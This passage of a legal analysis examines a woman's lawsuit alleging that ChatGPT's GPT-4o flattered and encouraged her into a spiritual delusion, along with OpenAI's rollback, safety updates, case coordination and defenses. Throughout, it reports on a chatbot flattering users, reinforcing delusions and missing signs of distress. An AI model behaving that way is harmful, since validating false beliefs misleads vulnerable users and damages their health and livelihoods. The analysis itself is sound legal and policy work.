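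OpenAI's response to this knowledge bears on negligence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. A jury might well think that a reasonable company would have started looking for distress after the March emails, or after April at the latest. All of this comes from journalism for now, and Madden's lawyers would have to establish it through witnesses and documents.

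### As evidence of a defective design

The rollback helps Madden less here, because OpenAI's admissions concern a version that she apparently did not use for spiritual conversations. Her lawyers would have to show that the model she used in June was also defective, since a jury cannot simply assume that it had the same faults.

The rollback helps Madden show that a safer design was possible. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's personality for hundreds of millions of people in about a day. It also had versions from before March, and if those flattered users less, they are alternatives that OpenAI had already built and sold.

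Under the risk-benefit test, OpenAI could argue that going back that far would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding that helped a great many users, while serious harm was rare. The argument has some force, but the company would have to explain why it could not keep those improvements and train away more of the flattery. Its release of the less validating GPT-5 that August suggests that it could have done so, given a few months.

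### OpenAI's side

By OpenAI's account, it noticed its mistake within days, reversed it and explained it publicly in unusual detail, including the embarrassing fact that its own testers had been uneasy. OpenAI learned of the problem in large part from users, who complained as soon as the update came out. Even so, a company trying to make people dependent would have had little reason to withdraw, within a week, a version that brought them back more often. The episode looks more like carelessness under commercial pressure than a plan to manipulate users.

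That would weaken a claim for punitive damages but would not defeat Madden's other claims. The account also does not cover the decision to leave a milder form of the problem in place, which probably matters more to Madden.

### What research can show about one user

Some evidence links chatbot use to poor mental health. In the fall of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who used it daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. However, people who are already struggling may use ChatGPT more, and the research examined emotional well-being rather than delusions. It also predated the updates of spring 2025.

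The research that Brooks's lawyers attribute to OpenAI comes closer to the mechanism Madden alleges. By their account, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. That effect is much milder than coming to believe that one is not human, but it suggests that flattery can strengthen a belief as well as please the person who holds it.

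In October 2025, the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford tested GPT-5 against GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The MIT lab also found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated mental health crises, though still weak when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. These results support the view that GPT-4o could have been safer. The weakness in long conversations is more troubling, because Madden alleges that kind of gradual harm.

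Lawyers distinguish between whether a product can cause an injury and whether it caused a particular one. Studies mostly address the first question. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people had a first psychotic episode in a given year, and that heavy chatbot use raised the rate to 2 in 10,000. Half of the heavy users who fell ill would have fallen ill anyway, so the statistics alone would put the chance that chatbot use caused Madden's illness at 50%, and she has to show that it is more than 50%. None of the studies above measured such a rate, and even a good estimate would have to be combined with her own history.

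OpenAI could run a more direct test if it has kept the old versions. Researchers could give Madden's prompts, along with the preceding conversation, to the April update, the version she was using and one from before March. They would need to repeat each prompt many times, because the answers vary, and have psychiatrists rate the replies without knowing which version produced them. If the version she used encouraged her far more often than the pre-March one, she would have strong evidence that OpenAI's spring updates made ChatGPT more dangerous to her. If all three responded alike, the updates would have little bearing on her case, and the dispute would again be about GPT-4o's basic design and what she had typed.

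## OpenAI's response and the case in court

In its first statement on the November 2025 suits, OpenAI expressed sympathy, promised to review the filings, and wrote that it trains ChatGPT to recognize and respond to distress, according to California Insider's *OpenAI Hit With 7 Lawsuits Alleging ChatGPT Coached Users to Suicide*.

OpenAI published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) on 25 November, the day it answered the Raine suit in court. It promised to start with the facts and to treat private information with care. It also objected that the Raines had quoted "selective portions" of their son's chats that "require more context." Its only comment on the newer suits was that it was still reviewing them. In February 2026, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out important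 circumstances.

That is a fair point about Madden's case, but it is not a denial, and OpenAI does not discuss her account in any of these statements.

### Safety changes before the suit

Before Madden sued, OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem she describes. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, it wrote that in rare instances GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency." Failing to recognize a delusion is a lesser fault than encouraging one, and OpenAI did not say what had happened to the users. The company therefore knew of such cases by August, about two months after Madden's spiritual conversations reportedly began.

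The same day, OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also wrote that ChatGPT should help users think through a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" rather than answer it, and that new behavior for such decisions was coming soon. Quitting a job is a similar decision, so Madden's lawyers can compare the advice she says she got with OpenAI's own standard.

A few days later OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then restored the old model for paying users who objected. Some of them wanted more time to switch and preferred GPT-4o's warmth, according to OpenAI (2026). The restoration may be harder to defend than the August admission, because OpenAI brought back a model that it had just said could miss signs of delusion, and did so partly for the warmth that the suits attack. Its importance to Madden's case depends on whether she was still using GPT-4o by then.

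The largest change came on 3 October, when OpenAI updated GPT-5 with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. It published the results on 27 October, ten days before Madden sued, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people, though the groups overlap. The estimates are rough, because even an accurate test for something rare can flag more healthy people than ill ones.

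OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT was giving fewer substandard answers. It wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, then estimated how often ChatGPT's answers to real users did not fully comply with them. By its estimate, that rate fell by 65% in both difficult mental health conversations and conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% where users seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot. The baseline was the 15 August version of GPT-5, so these figures do not compare the new model with the one Madden used.

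For that comparison, OpenAI had clinicians rate more than 1,800 answers to difficult prompts. By their ratings, the new model gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in mental health conversations, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so some ratings were close calls.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the largest improvement, from 27% to 93% acceptable answers on a test that included signs of delusion, psychosis and mania. Language models graded the answers. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the starting score exaggerates how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use. OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations, but that figure covers suicide and self-harm, whereas Madden alleges a delusion that grew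 over weeks.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of chatbots, also found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o, though even updated models behaved badly at substantial rates.

The October update supports Madden's argument that a safer design was feasible, because only seven weeks separate the two versions of GPT-5 that OpenAI compared. OpenAI could reply that the work began earlier or relied on methods it did not have that spring. If the update came after her injury, section 1151 of the Evidence Code would stop her from using it to prove negligence. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the rule does not apply to strict liability, so she could still use the update for her strict liability claims.

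### Safety changes after the suit

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about three months after Madden sued. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered what people had liked about it. It did not mention safety. The company announced the removal on 29 January, the day before a hearing on the lawsuits, but it retired several other models at the same time, so the removal is poor evidence that OpenAI thought GPT-4o was dangerous.

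GPT-4o remained available through the API, the interface that software developers use, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between chatbots' behavior in the API and in the chat interface, so if Madden's experts tested GPT-4o through the API, they might not reproduce what she saw.

In its February update, OpenAI announced a "trusted contact" feature that would let an adult choose someone for ChatGPT to notify when the user might need support. The feature resembles the emergency-contact reports that the suits seek, but it is voluntary. It might have alerted Madden's parents if she had signed up while she was well.

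OpenAI also said it was testing its models in simulated long conversations about mental health, which addresses the criticism that it had tested them one question at a time. A feature called safety summaries is meant to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only gradually. OpenAI limits the feature to self-harm and harm to others, so it would not cover a delusion like the one Madden describes unless she had also mentioned suicide or violence.

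### From eight cases to 33

On 14 November 2025, eight days after Madden sued, the Judicial Council, which oversees California's courts, received the petition to coordinate the cases. Coordination puts similar suits from different counties before one judge, who manages the evidence and motions for all of them. Each plaintiff keeps their own claims and damages, and the cases can go to separate trials, unlike in a class action.

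The petition covered the seven November suits and *Raine*. Madden's lawyers argued that all eight involved the same defendants and the same version of the same product. They expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses under oath. Sharing that work matters to Madden, whose financial losses alone might not justify the cost of a separate case against OpenAI.

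OpenAI filed a brief supporting the petition to coordinate the cases. Coordination would spare it from defending similar cases in several courts, but it could lose an important point in all of them at once. The Raines and First County Bank, which had brought a separate suit, opposed the petition. The Raines had reason to object because OpenAI had already answered their complaint, and they might have to wait for newer cases to catch up.

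Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California heard arguments on 30 January 2026 and granted the petition on 3 February. His order joined 12 cases and recommended San Francisco as the site. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) puts the number at 13. The extra case may be a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton, which the plaintiffs had added to their list but Murphy left out because he had no proof of proper notice.

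Murphy also paused the cases until a trial judge took over. During the pause, nobody could file motions about evidence or continue with challenges to the complaints, such as a demurrer. The order did not address whether the plaintiffs' claims were sound.

Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding. In August 2026 he approved a plaintiffs' leadership team with four lead lawyers, one liaison and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned the lawyers to work together without "undue disagreement or delay." By then some of the suits also named Microsoft, which was not a defendant in Madden's original complaint.

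The group of coordinated cases keeps growing. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four suits in San Francisco on 14 October and expected to add them to the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose father describes his death in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published on 1 December 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), published the same day, reports 33 coordinated cases.

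Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March 2026, more than a month after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the service. His case concerns a later model, so the lawyers can no longer argue that every suit involves the same version. Evidence about GPT-4o's training will still be central to Madden's claims, but it may matter less to some newer plaintiffs.

**No reported ruling decides any of Madden's own claims, and no trial date for her is public.** The latest order covered by the press is an organizational one about the plaintiffs' leadership. Murphy's pause was due to end when a trial judge took over, so OpenAI may since have challenged the complaints. The court's docket would list any filing or ruling that the press has missed.

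Other courts may address some of the same questions first. In Emily Lyons's federal suit over a murder-suicide, OpenAI argued that the case was too similar to one in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg let Lyons's suit continue, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports. Nine states are also suing OpenAI in their own courts. The states' cases cannot decide Madden's, but they could uncover documents that help her lawyers.

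### Whether ChatGPT is a product

OpenAI's broadest defense is that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product-liability law. In the coordinated proceeding, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service," according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs reply that they are suing over features that OpenAI chose and built. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, calls these "deliberate design decisions" that put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. The defense applies to four of Madden's five claims, which rest on product-liability theories.

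Madden's most useful comparison is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case that the same two groups brought over a boy's suicide. Character.AI also argued that its chatbot was a service. In 2025 the judge treated it as a product for claims about specific design features and let much of the case proceed. That was an early ruling on the allegations, so it did not establish that the chatbot caused the death. It also came from a federal trial court in Florida, so Schulman does not have to follow it in California, though he may find its reasoning persuasive.

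Both sides can draw on *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a social media case in Los Angeles. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. The jury did not decide the product-liability claims. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had considered the companies' challenge to those claims in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023). According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for the opposite result, the court held that the platforms were services because they were not tangible. It also thought the usual tests for a defect would not work when everyone uses social media differently.

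*K.G.M.* does not bind Schulman either, because a jury's verdict decides only the case before it and Kuhl is a trial judge of the same rank. Another California court took a different view in *Neville v. Snap*, a case about drug sales on Snapchat. It called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims proceed. Only a California appeals court or the state's Supreme Court could settle the question for trial judges.

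The point about different uses could weaken Madden's case, since ChatGPT writes a new answer for every user. Her best reply is that users share the same underlying model. In April 2025, a single update made ChatGPT more flattering toward users in general, which is hard to explain without a common design.

If Schulman followed Kuhl, Madden would lose her two strict-liability claims but might still win on negligence, as the plaintiff in *K.G.M.* did. But her negligence claims are also worded as defective-design claims, and the court in *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023) dismissed a negligent-design claim because Facebook was more like a service than a product. Her lawyers might have to rewrite hers as ordinary negligence claims. California judges usually allow that, so losing the argument about products would narrow her case but not necessarily end it.

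### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from many claims over content that other people provide. The National Law Review article lists it as a defense that AI companies may raise. Plaintiffs usually answer that they are suing over a product's design, not third-party content. Madden can also argue that ChatGPT itself generated the messages she complains about. OpenAI could respond that her prompts shaped them, but asking for spiritual guidance is different from writing the reply. The defense could apply to an adult survivor's claims, though it looks weak on these facts.

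In *Garcia*, Character.AI argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output. The judge allowed the company to assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. The plaintiffs emphasize design partly to avoid this argument.

If OpenAI makes the same argument against Madden, the religious content could strengthen it. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), the US Supreme Court held that a jury may not decide whether religious beliefs are true. Madden's lawyers would do better to focus on whether OpenAI took reasonable care with a user who was losing touch with reality than on whether divine forces could wipe out a debt.

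### User conduct and the terms of use

In the Raine case, OpenAI argued that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT, broken its terms and ignored its requests to seek help. The family's lawyer called that response disturbing and said it did not address the rushed launch of GPT-4o or the chatbot's part in the boy's suicidal thinking, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

The accusation of misuse fits Madden poorly. By her account, she asked a general-purpose chatbot about spirituality, which is a foreseeable use. OpenAI could still have a better argument if, for example, her logs show that she ignored clear advice to get help.

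Under California law, a jury can reduce a plaintiff's damages by her share of the fault. If it set Madden's damages at $500,000 and found her 40% responsible, she would receive $300,000. Her lawyers would presumably reply that someone who is psychotic cannot be expected to weigh advice carefully, though that argument is less convincing for any decisions she made before she became ill.

OpenAI's terms are a greater threat to Madden than to the families of teenagers, because minors can often cancel contracts and adults generally cannot. The arbitration clause could take her case out of court, and the liability cap could leave her with very little. Her lawyers can argue that the terms are unconscionable and can also rely on California's rule against contracts that excuse a company from liability for its own fraud or willful injury. The longer OpenAI litigates in court, the more it may weaken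 its right to arbitrate.

### Causation

OpenAI's answer in *Raine* also disputes that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI mainly argues that ChatGPT directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. The family's reply focuses on what else the chatbot said to him. Repeated advice to seek help does not cancel out a few answers that encouraged suicide, but it does make the product harder to portray as uniformly harmful.

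OpenAI could use both arguments against Madden if her logs and medical records, which are not public, support them. Because she survived, she can testify about why she quit her job and what she believed at the time, and OpenAI's lawyers can question her about it. She also doesn't face an argument that defendants may make in the death cases, that suicide was an independent act that broke the chain of causation.

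A related defense is that the harm was unforeseeable. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. That argument is weaker against Madden because she was the user, she alleges harm to herself, and OpenAI had heard from people with similar beliefs about ChatGPT several months before her crisis.
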